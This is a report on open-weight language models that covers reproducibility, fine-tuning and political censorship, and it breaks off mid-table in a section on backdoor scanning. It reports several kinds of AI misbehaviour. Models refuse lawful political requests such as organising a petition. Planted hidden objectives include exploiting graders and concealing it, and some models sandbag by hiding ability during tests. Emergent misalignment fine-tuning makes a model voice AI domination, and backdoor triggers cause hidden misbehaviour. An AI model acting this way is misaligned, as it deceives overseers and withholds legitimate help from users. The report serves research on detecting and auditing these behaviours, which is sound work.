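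The same open model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and found that their scores on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9.5 points. *compar:IA* (2026), from the French government's model-comparison project, describes the risk that some hosts may store the weights in fewer bits without telling customers.

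Open weights let customers investigate whether a host is running the advertised model. They can use a local copy to calculate how likely that model would be to produce the tokens the host returned. Customers of a closed model have no reference copy for this comparison. *DiFR* (2025) describes such a test on about 500,000 tokens from each of several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, and the hosts' results differed substantially. A high divergence score shows that a host's setup differs from the reference copy, but not that its answers are worse.

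### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with the necessary code and data, but only five were complete enough to run. The researchers repeated most experiments 30 times and counted an original result as reproduced if it fell within the range that covered 95% of the new results.

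| Task in the original study | Original results reproduced | Approximate cost of the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code between languages | None of 2 | $450 |
| Summarising code | None | $30 |
| Writing text-search patterns | 5 of 26 | $30 |
| Finding security flaws | About two-thirds | $36 |
| Parsing computer logs | 25 of 32 | $40 |

The replication team reproduced two of the five studies in part and none fully. The largest discrepancy was in code translation, where the original paper reported that 79.9% of translations from Python worked, compared with 46% to 55% in the reruns. The original paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so the replicators had to guess.

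Most of these failures had nothing to do with closed models, so they are weak evidence for releasing weights openly. Among the 18 papers that looked complete, six had missing files, six had problems with the versions of supporting software, and five depended on retired models. (Some papers had several of these problems.) A downloadable model would have solved only the last problem. Angermeir and colleagues also did not compare these studies with ones that used open models, which might have failed just as often for lack of code.

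In a 2024 study, the political scientists Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave language models and human crowd workers the same labelling tasks repeatedly over several months. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report that the language models' labels varied more than the humans' did, except for those from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own machine, which varied less.

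Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would not require replications to produce identical output. They want researchers to run a model several times and report the average and spread, and would accept a replication whose result falls within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations. In one of their tests, the open model Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144, on a scale from 0 to 1, at classifying political advertisements. Two standard deviations on either side of the average gives a range of roughly 0.511 to 0.515. Three runs are too few to rely on, but with a range this narrow, a change of inference software could easily push a replication outside it. The scores also show that a model can be very consistent and still make many mistakes.

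*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) suggests that researchers who need a closed model because it performs best also run an open model on the same task as a baseline. If the closed model later disappears, others can still repeat part of the study.

### Checking what developers report

The best-known attempt to verify an open developer's work is the effort to replicate DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on the training method, in which a model tries many problems and is rewarded when a program confirms that its answer is correct. It did not publish the training data or all the details of the procedure. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, reports that several teams reached comparable performance with similar methods and open data.

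One of them, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to match the 47% that DeepSeek had reported on a mathematics competition after applying the method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team reached only 30% with the same model when it followed the published recipe. After four changes to the training procedure, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps, and it released its code and data. This supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works, but DeepSeek's description was not enough to repeat the result. The team needed DeepSeek's paper and another company's open model, but not R1's weights.

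The weights mattered more when outsiders tested DeepSeek's account of an "aha moment" during training, when the model began to stop and reconsider its own reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the public model DeepSeek had started from and found that it already did this before DeepSeek's training. They also found a reason for the longer answers that had little to do with better thinking. The training method divided the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so each token of a long wrong answer was penalized less than each token of a short one.

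Later work casts doubt on some of the replications, many of which started from Qwen models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one such model with random rewards. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help other model families, including Llama and the fully open Olmo. Results from a replication on Qwen alone may therefore reflect what Qwen had already learned as much as the new method.

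One possible explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Qwen2.5 model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time, while a Llama model did so less than 4% of the time. On questions published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen reproduced none. The MATH-500 questions were probably in its training data, in which case its benchmark score overstated its ability. Outsiders cannot confirm this because Alibaba has not published the data.

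Some corrections can be made without access to a model's weights. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick had placed second on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the version that the public could download, it placed 32nd. An API to the released model would have been enough to expose the difference, as it would be for most comparisons of final scores. Weights help most when outsiders need to examine an earlier stage of the model, train it further or look at its internal activity.

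Outsiders cannot learn from a model's weights how much its training cost, where the training text came from or whether the developer removed test questions from it. Most developers do not disclose this information, and according to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, Ai2's Olmo is the only notable exception. Researchers can search Olmo's training data for a benchmark question before trusting the score, or change one part of the training process and train the model again. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match the model's answers word for word. However, most people want to know about other models. A finding about how Olmo memorises text suggests what to look for in Qwen or GPT, but researchers still have to check whether it holds for those models.

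### Which researchers use open models

For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models. Software trained on labelled examples then picked out the papers that used a model for research, excluding those that only mentioned one or used it to help with writing. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on the 63,172 that used a single model family, because a paper that compares many models gives little evidence of which one its authors prefer.

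Among those papers, the share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families had reached 44.0% by then, and Qwen accounted for half of that. Biomedicine seems to have adopted open-weight models more slowly, judging by Wolfrath and colleagues' figure of 12.2%, though their count starts earlier and covers only models named in abstracts.

Dunivin also compared authors by country, using the affiliations of each paper's first and last authors. After adjustment for date and field, the odds of choosing an open model were 2.23 times as high at Chinese institutions as in papers with no visible link to China. The whole difference came from Chinese models:

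| Model used in 2026 (adjusted shares) | Chinese institutions | No visible link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open-weight | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open-weight | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Dunivin concludes that scientists are not choosing these models for their openness itself, because Chinese institutions would then prefer Western open models too. This argument is persuasive about the gap between papers with and without a link to China, but it doesn't explain why more than a quarter of the papers without a link also used open models. Cost, privacy or repeatability could all have played a part. The country figures are also uncertain, because Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. That is largely why the open share is 35.8% in the sample used for this comparison and 44.0% overall.

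The study's main weakness on the question of who can take part is that it does not measure wealth. Some Chinese universities are among the best funded in the world, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not officially offer their services in mainland China. Open weights probably widen participation there by giving researchers a way around this restriction, which is a different benefit from helping institutions that lack money.

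### What academic budgets can cover

Both open and closed models are affordable for ordinary research tasks, such as labeling political speeches, so researchers don't need open weights to stay within budget. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera estimate that renting a suitable chip for the models in their book costs $0.50 to $1.50 an hour, or $25 to $75 for 50 hours of work. Four of the five replications by Angermeir and colleagues cost $40 or less through OpenAI's API.

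Budgets limit researchers who want to train models or study the internals of large ones. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources and found that most had no money for renting cloud computers. It also showed that four chips could train a 1-billion-parameter model in 18 days. That is useful for many experiments, but Kimi K3 has 2,800 times as many parameters. Even running K3 for 50 hours on the recommended 64 accelerators would cost $6,400 if each rented for $2 an hour, so free weights are of little use to a department that cannot pay for computing.

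Shared infrastructure can close part of the gap. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large open models running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program on a laptop, specifying which internal activity to record or alter, and sends it to the service. The service runs it on the model and returns only the requested results. Many people can use one copy at once, so none has to pay for a whole server. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues designed the system for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B and describe it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). The project still decides which models to host and whom to admit, so researchers elsewhere may depend on their own governments to build something similar.

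### An experiment that needed the weights

Research on "emergent misalignment" shows what access to a model's internals adds. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The team used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service and had no access to GPT-4o's weights.

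Researchers could observe the behaviour through hosted access, but not what had changed inside the model. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated those internal changes in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*.

1. They fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice until it gave harmful answers on other subjects as well. A hosted service could have managed something similar, although they deliberately changed very few numbers so that they could examine each change.
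2. They recorded the model's internal activity, which at each layer is a long list of numbers, during harmful and harmless answers. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a "direction" in which the two kinds of answer differed. This step needed the weights.
3. They added this direction to the activity of the original, well-behaved model, which then began to give harmful answers. They also removed it from the fine-tuned model. If *h* is the activity and *d* is the direction scaled to length 1, removal replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*. Harmful answers became much rarer. This step needed the weights too, because the team had to alter the calculation while the model was running.
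4. They removed the same direction from models that they had fine-tuned on other data, and it worked there as well. The different kinds of bad training had apparently produced much the same internal change.

Steps 2 and 3 provide evidence that the correlation is causal. A researcher with only API access could have collected thousands of harmful answers without learning whether they had a common source.

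An in-house team can do this kind of work without publishing any weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that controlled the harmful behaviour, including one associated with toxic characters in the training text. They could study a stronger model than Soligo and colleagues could, and the one in which the problem had first appeared. But outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4o, whereas anyone with a suitable machine can repeat the Qwen experiment or check it for mistakes. The two teams' results agree despite their different methods and models, so together they are better evidence than either result alone.

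Research access programmes could in principle let outsiders take the same steps. The National Deep Inference Fabric already lets people record and alter a model's activity without holding its weights, and a closed developer could build a similar service for approved researchers. The developer would have to accept some risk, because detailed recordings can help a competitor copy parts of a model. Such a programme might serve science nearly as well as open weights for a single well-defined project, but it would be less useful for replication, because the developer would have to keep the old model running for every later team.

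## Experiments on adapting models and changing their values

Researchers alter a model's weights to learn how it works, but most people who alter them want the model to do a particular job better or follow different rules. Fine-tuning can make a small open-weight model match a much larger general model on a narrow task. However, the gain is often short-lived, and a closed provider's fine-tuning service might have produced it too. Open weights make a clearer difference when people want to change a model's values, because its developer may be unwilling or legally unable to do so.

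### Ways to adapt a model

The simplest way to adapt a model is prompting. The user writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the weights do not change. Retrieval adds a program that searches a collection of documents and copies the relevant passages into the prompt. It suits facts that change often, because replacing a document does not require retraining the model. Both methods work with open and closed models.

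Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model conventions that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as how a particular hospital classifies its reports. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models customers may tune, by what method and on what data.

Someone who has the weights can retrain all of them, but this takes a lot of memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter during training, or 192 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs far less. It freezes each original matrix of weights, *W*, and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

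*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*. The rank *r* limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its strength. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, which is 1/128 as many. Adapting four such matrices in each of a model's 32 layers would mean training 16.8 million numbers, as many as one full matrix contains. At 16 bits each, these numbers take up about 34 megabytes, so a company can keep dozens of adapters for one model.

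*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) used rank 16 with α = 32, which multiplies *BA* by 2. After training, the user can permanently add this scaled product to *W*, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes this procedure for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on more than 40,000 patient records.

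### Small tuned models against larger general ones

*Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Google's Gemma 3 12B to read reports of head scans and label the age of any bleeding. GPT-4o labelled the 2,000 real reports used for training, and radiologists labelled the 100 used for testing. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). Training on the real reports raised Gemma's score from 0.667 to 0.845, while GPT-4o scored 0.850. Training on 2,000 artificial reports written by GPT-4o left Gemma slightly worse than before.

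Gemma learned from GPT-4o's labels, including the mistakes in them, and both models were poor at recognising old bleeding. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the tie does not show how Gemma would compare with the best models of 2026.

Lai, Zhang and colleagues tuned seven open models to find errors in Chinese ultrasound reports (*From zero-shot to fine-tuning*, 2026). They trained the models on 1,050 reports, most of which contained errors that radiologists had planted. The best tuned model, Qwen3-14B, narrowly beat Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro on planted errors but lost to it on naturally occurring ones. Qwen may have learned how the radiologists planted errors, although some other tuned models did better on the naturally occurring ones.

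Tuning has its clearest advantage in sorting texts into categories. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with only 3 billion parameters beat Claude Opus 4.6 on two test sets, even when Claude's prompt included five examples. The table shows F1 scores, which can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Task | Test set | Tuned open model | General closed model |
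|---|---|---|---|
| Age of bleeding in head scans | 100 reports | Gemma 3 12B: 0.845 | GPT-4o: 0.850 |
| Planted errors in ultrasound reports | 300 reports | Qwen3-14B: 0.739 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.727 |
| Natural errors in ultrasound reports | 300 reports | Qwen3-14B: 0.713 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.784 |
| Text classification, first set | 400 texts | Llama 3.2 3B: 0.860 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.823 |
| Text classification, second set | 533 texts | Llama 3.2 3B: 0.785 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.752 |

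Marking essays is harder. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) reports that tuning raised the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.222 to 0.353. The best tuned version performed about as well as GPT-5-mini, a small closed model.

For languages with little training text, adapting an open model may reduce cost more than it improves accuracy. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested Greek versions of a Qwen model on 5,156 questions. Accuracy on mathematics, common sense and logic varied by about 6 to 12 percentage points between versions. Repeated training runs alone could differ by almost 8 points, so the results do not show which version is best in any of these subjects. But the versions tuned only on reasoning used 268 to 294 words per correct answer, compared with 1,352 for the original model. The saving in tokens, which determine the price, was smaller, and in some model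 families it disappeared. The paper compares these versions with the original model, so it does not show whether a stronger closed model would serve Greek speakers better.

In *MedRECT* (2025), which covers mistakes in clinical notes, LoRA fine-tuning improved Qwen3-32B's ability to locate the faulty sentence by 9.0 percentage points in Japanese and 7.4 in English. It did not clearly improve the model's ability to tell whether a note contained a mistake.

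Some open models can compete with closed ones without being tuned. *AgentFloor* (2026) includes 30 tasks that test tool use, the ability to call other programs, which coding assistants depend on. The open model Gemma 4 26B, without tuning, succeeded about 60% of the time, as did GPT-5. A completed task cost $0.0022 with Gemma on a desktop Mac and $0.0327 with GPT-5, though Gemma was only about three times cheaper on a rented cloud chip. This result favours open weights on price, but it is not evidence that adapting them is useful.

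### What tuning costs

Mansuri and colleagues estimate that labelling a report costs $0.00016 on a local machine and $0.0024 through OpenAI's API. Preparing the tuned model cost about $6, which they calculate a hospital would recover with roughly 900 reports a year. But their local estimate assumes that an $8,000 graphics card is busy for 4,000 hours a year, long enough to label 18 million reports. A hospital that bought the card for this task alone would need to label about 1.1 million reports a year for three years to pay for it. With fewer reports, it would save money only if it already owned a suitable card or shared one among many tasks.

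Paying people to label training data can make a tuned open model more expensive than a proprietary one. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which Walmart sorted survey answers by topic, using models that are now old. A small open model trained on 21,000 labelled answers reached an F1 score of 96 out of 100, while GPT-3.5 reached 79 without training on those answers. The tuned model cost about $11,000, based on an estimate of the human labelling, and GPT-3.5 cost between $16 and $44. Some tasks need far fewer examples. *MedSlice* reports that small models trained on fewer than 500 clinical notes beat proprietary ones at dividing notes into sections.

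Mansuri and colleagues avoided the expense of human labels by using GPT-4o to label their training reports for $4.88. But a model trained on GPT-4o's labels can hardly surpass GPT-4o, so an organisation that wants to do better than the best general model usually has to pay experts to label the data.

### When the next general model catches up

Lai and colleagues' tuned version of Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, scored 0.585 on planted errors. That beat GPT-4o (0.482) and GPT-4.1 (0.565), both with examples in the prompt, but not OpenAI's o3 (0.635) or Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.727). A hospital relying on the tuned Llama would have fallen behind these last two models within about a year of GPT-4o's release. It could have caught up by tuning a newer open model on the same labelled reports, as Qwen3-14B's higher score shows, so the reports stay useful for longer than the tuned weights.

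Specialised models do worse on broad medical questions. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical version of Gemma, scored 5.9%, slightly below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real patient records than exam questions are. Several medical models that had improved on exams, including a small MedGemma, did worse on this test than the general models they came from. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) found that three medical models had no consistent advantage over general counterparts at extracting details from Japanese notes.

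Tuning can also damage other abilities. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) reports that medical training lowered models' scores on general tests, though mixing in some general training data recovered most of the loss for one 70-billion-parameter model.

Whether a tuned model outperforms a larger one depends on the task. Tuning works best when the task is narrow, the categories are fixed and the training examples resemble the real work. It helps less when the task needs the broad knowledge or capacity for long reasoning that a larger model already has.

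Each comparison in the table sets a tuned open model against a closed model that was only prompted, so none of them isolates the value of openness. OpenAI offered hosted tuning for GPT-4o, for example, and a tuned GPT-4o might have beaten the tuned Gemma. A fair test would train both models on the same examples. Without that test, these results show the value of tuning. Open weights add the option of tuning privately and keeping the tuned model.

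### The argument for user control over values

Developers have to decide how a model treats blasphemy, sex, alcohol, abortion and disputed borders. People and cultures disagree about these subjects, and no technical test can settle who is right. If a few companies supply most models, their content policies become rules for people who never agreed to them and cannot vote to change them. Supporters of open weights conclude that users should be able to change a model's policy themselves, as they can change its knowledge of law or medicine.

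Some people choose open models to escape "prescriptive censorship". *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, and found this motive alongside a desire for privacy, reliability and the chance to experiment. Difficult software and the better performance of closed models put people off. Because the forum's members are enthusiasts, the study can't show how common the wish to escape censorship is among users in general.

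Few people will ever retrain a model. In practice, open weights let more companies, governments and volunteer groups decide how a model should behave, and everyone else chooses among the models they produce. This gives users more choice than a single developer offers, but less control than if each user set a model's values. Someone who uses an open model unmodified also accepts its original developer's values.

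### How often models refuse political requests

Those original values can be specific. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition. They wrote three versions of each request, changing only the names of cities and the government, and counted outright refusals.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
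|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American closed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising supported the government. Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canada, but refused to help with the same petition in China and pointed to official channels. American models also refused more often when the setting was China, so the sensitivity is not unique to Chinese developers.

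A separate test by Liu and colleagues of requests to do political harm is less conclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points wider for those requests than for other harmful ones, but nearly a quarter of the possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a result at least as large. Most of the Chinese models have public weights, while the American ones are closed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of openness from that of country of origin.

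Counting refusals also misses subtler forms of control. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected 23% of requests made in Chinese, for instance by giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2% of the same requests in English. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 often mentioned sensitive facts in its visible reasoning but left them out of its answer.

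Political refusals are rare in ordinary business use. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) recorded 18 refusals (0.08%) in 23,736 attempts by eight Chinese models to answer financial questions. Most concerned the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. That rate would be acceptable to a bank but not to a journalist who writes about China.

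Closed Western models are cautious in other ways. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the models complied with requests involving these claims nearly as often as with requests involving harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving the critical claims and 70% of those involving harmless ones, which suggests general caution about politics rather than special protection for China.

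### What Perplexity changed in R1

According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek's training built some of R1's censorship into the weights, and filters on the company's servers can also interrupt or overwrite answers in its official app. A downloaded copy of R1 runs without those filters but still has the censorship built into its weights.

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original avoided. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the training data contained 40,000 prompts and covered about 300 censored topics. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* says the prompts came from users who had given permission, and that Perplexity removed personal information from them.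 The Decoder notes that the company did not disclose where it got the new answers.

The model page for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human reviewers and other language models judged whether the model evaded questions or gave overly sanitised replies. Perplexity also ran benchmarks and found that the model's reasoning was as good as the original's.

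Perplexity calls R1 1776 "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but a test for evasion cannot establish that, because a model can answer every question about Taiwan and still slant its answers. Perplexity chose the topics, the new answers and the test, so anyone who adopts the model exchanges DeepSeek's editorial decisions for Perplexity's. They can, however, compare it with DeepSeek's original and alter either one.

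Outsiders soon found that some of the censorship remained. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model answered questions on Chinese politics. When its weights were stored in 8 bits to save memory, it refused questions on ten groups of topics that it had answered at full precision, and would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Perplexity's API had the same problem, because the company had tested the full-precision model but was serving a compressed one. Perplexity fixed this by 8 April 2025.

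Retraining had apparently weakened the old refusals without erasing them, and a small loss of precision brought them back. Results also vary between studies. *R1dacted* (2025) ran 10,030 sensitive prompts on DeepSeek's six smaller distilled models and found very little censorship, whereas Rager and colleagues found a good deal in the 70-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different tests and definitions, so finding little censorship on one set of questions is weak evidence that a model is free of political restrictions.

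This case supports open weights better than the medical comparisons do, because tuning the model through DeepSeek's own service was not a realistic substitute. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity, so DeepSeek could hardly have sold a service that removed those restrictions. Because the weights were public, a foreign company could remove most of the restrictions, and independent researchers could discover what it had missed. But the full model has 671 billion parameters, and few groups could afford to retrain it.

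### Protections for other people

The argument for user control is strongest when a restriction affects only the user. An adult who wants frank answers about religion or drugs bears most of the consequences of getting them. But a refusal to produce sexual images of a real person protects someone outside the conversation who has not consented. Respect for the user's values does not justify removing that protection, yet anyone who can retrain a model can remove both kinds of restriction.

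Tse and colleagues add that one person who strips out a model's safeguards can share the altered copy with many others. Tuning a model for an innocent purpose can also weaken its safeguards. A clinic that trains a model on medical notes may make it refuse fewer dangerous requests, and may not notice unless it repeats the safety tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for research on open models whose safeguards resist harmful tuning, and for testing on the assumption that someone will try to remove those safeguards.

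An alternative proposal to open release is for closed services to let customers adjust a model's values. The provider would keep a minimum set of fixed rules to protect other people and let customers change the rest, such as how the model discusses religion, how explicit its fiction is or which side of a dispute it presents first. It could do this with settings, standing instructions or separate adapters for different communities. Unlike the publisher of an open model, the provider could also watch for abuse.

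Adjustable services could probably meet most everyday demands for different values without users having to run their own models. But the provider decides which rules are adjustable, and people disagree about that too. A government may regard criticism of its leaders as a harm to others, while its citizens regard it as a right. Competition between closed providers helps if they are subject to different governments and willing to serve the same users. Otherwise, a downloaded model may be the only one whose political rules a user can change.

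## Experiments on finding flaws in released weights

Anyone who adopts an open-weight model takes on its hidden flaws, which can range from slanted answers to a secret phrase that makes it misbehave. As applied to weights, the many-eyes argument depends on inspectors who experiment on the model. Trials so far suggest that having the weights helps inspectors find some flaws that API access would not reveal, though not reliably, and that removing a flaw from every copy is harder than finding it.

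### What an inspector can do with the weights

Inspectors with access to a model's weights can train a probe, a small classifier that detects a particular pattern in the model's internal activity. They can also compute gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each part of the input would affect the output. A program can use the gradients to search for a prompt that causes bad behaviour, while an API customer would have to guess. Inspectors can subtract one version of a model from another to see which weights later training changed. They can also run as many tests as their hardware allows, whereas an API provider might close their account for sending thousands of dangerous-looking requests.

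A model's internal activity can reveal things that its answers do not. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tests whether 11 models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Probes of one small Llama model's internal activity scored 0.873, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's answers were right 50.8% of the time. The gap was smaller in some other models.

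A thorough inspector would want access to the training data and the process that produced the model, as well as the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes both in its definition of white-box access, but most open releases leave them out.

### Audits of models with planted secrets

Researchers can test how well inspectors find flaws by planting one in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access and no training data, did not.

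The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data, so the game cannot show how much the weights contributed. The successful methods included searching the training data, which people who download Kimi K3 or Qwen cannot do.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the audit many times. They made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russian interests, and trained the models not to disclose it. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. Using only ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of audits.

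The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered internal activity were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on those trained most strongly not to confess. One tool that pushed the models towards honesty did particularly badly, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

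These results weaken the claim that inspectors need white-box access, but less than they seem to. Someone with the weights can always have the model continue raw text or start its reply with chosen words, while a provider can block its customers from doing either. A better investigator might also get more from the same white-box tools. When the agent examined a model that cheated on programming tests, the internal features pointed to test formats, but the agent kept asking the model general questions about code.

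*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success with a method that does need the weights, on a narrower test of seven smaller AuditBench models. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour clearly and often, so the result is weak evidence that the method finds subtler behaviours. Subtle behaviours are also hard to find with prompts alone. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without the weights missed a planted loyalty unless they knew whom it favoured.

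Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark does not measure false accusations. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included innocent models in a game run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid part of their ability during tests. The other three were innocent but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might arouse suspicion.

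A second team spent 160 person-hours examining the five models with prompts and probes. It wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging and missed one of the two that were, so it classified one model correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which it could also fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

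Fine-tuning was more useful for restoring hidden ability than for detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An owner who only wants a model's full ability can fine-tune it without knowing whether it was sandbagging, and a provider's hosted fine-tuning service might allow this too.

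### Scanning for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. A dishonest developer could plant one, as could an outsider who slips poisoned examples into the training data.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for open-weight models that relies on three signs of a backdoor:

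- The trigger dominates the model's attention, the calculation that determines how much each part of the input affects the next token.
- The model tends to reproduce fragments of the poisoned training examples when the prompt consists of markers from its chat format.
- Parts of the trigger often work as well as the whole.

The scanner collects the leaked fragments, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. It needs the model files, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model.

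*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes of the same original. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method depends on the original model and other fine-tunes of it being public, as they are in an open ecosystem.

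In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested a simpler search, which tries about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranks them by how often they cause the bad behaviour. They put the real trigger on the list and assumed the defender knew which behaviour to look for, so their results are optimistic. The search needs only the model's answers, but with about 150 test prompts per token it takes some 3.6 million requests. A provider would probably block a customer who sent that many requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Three gradient-based searches never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

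The table gives the main results. The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover only backdoors that produce a fixed output.

| Method | Size of models (parameters) | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
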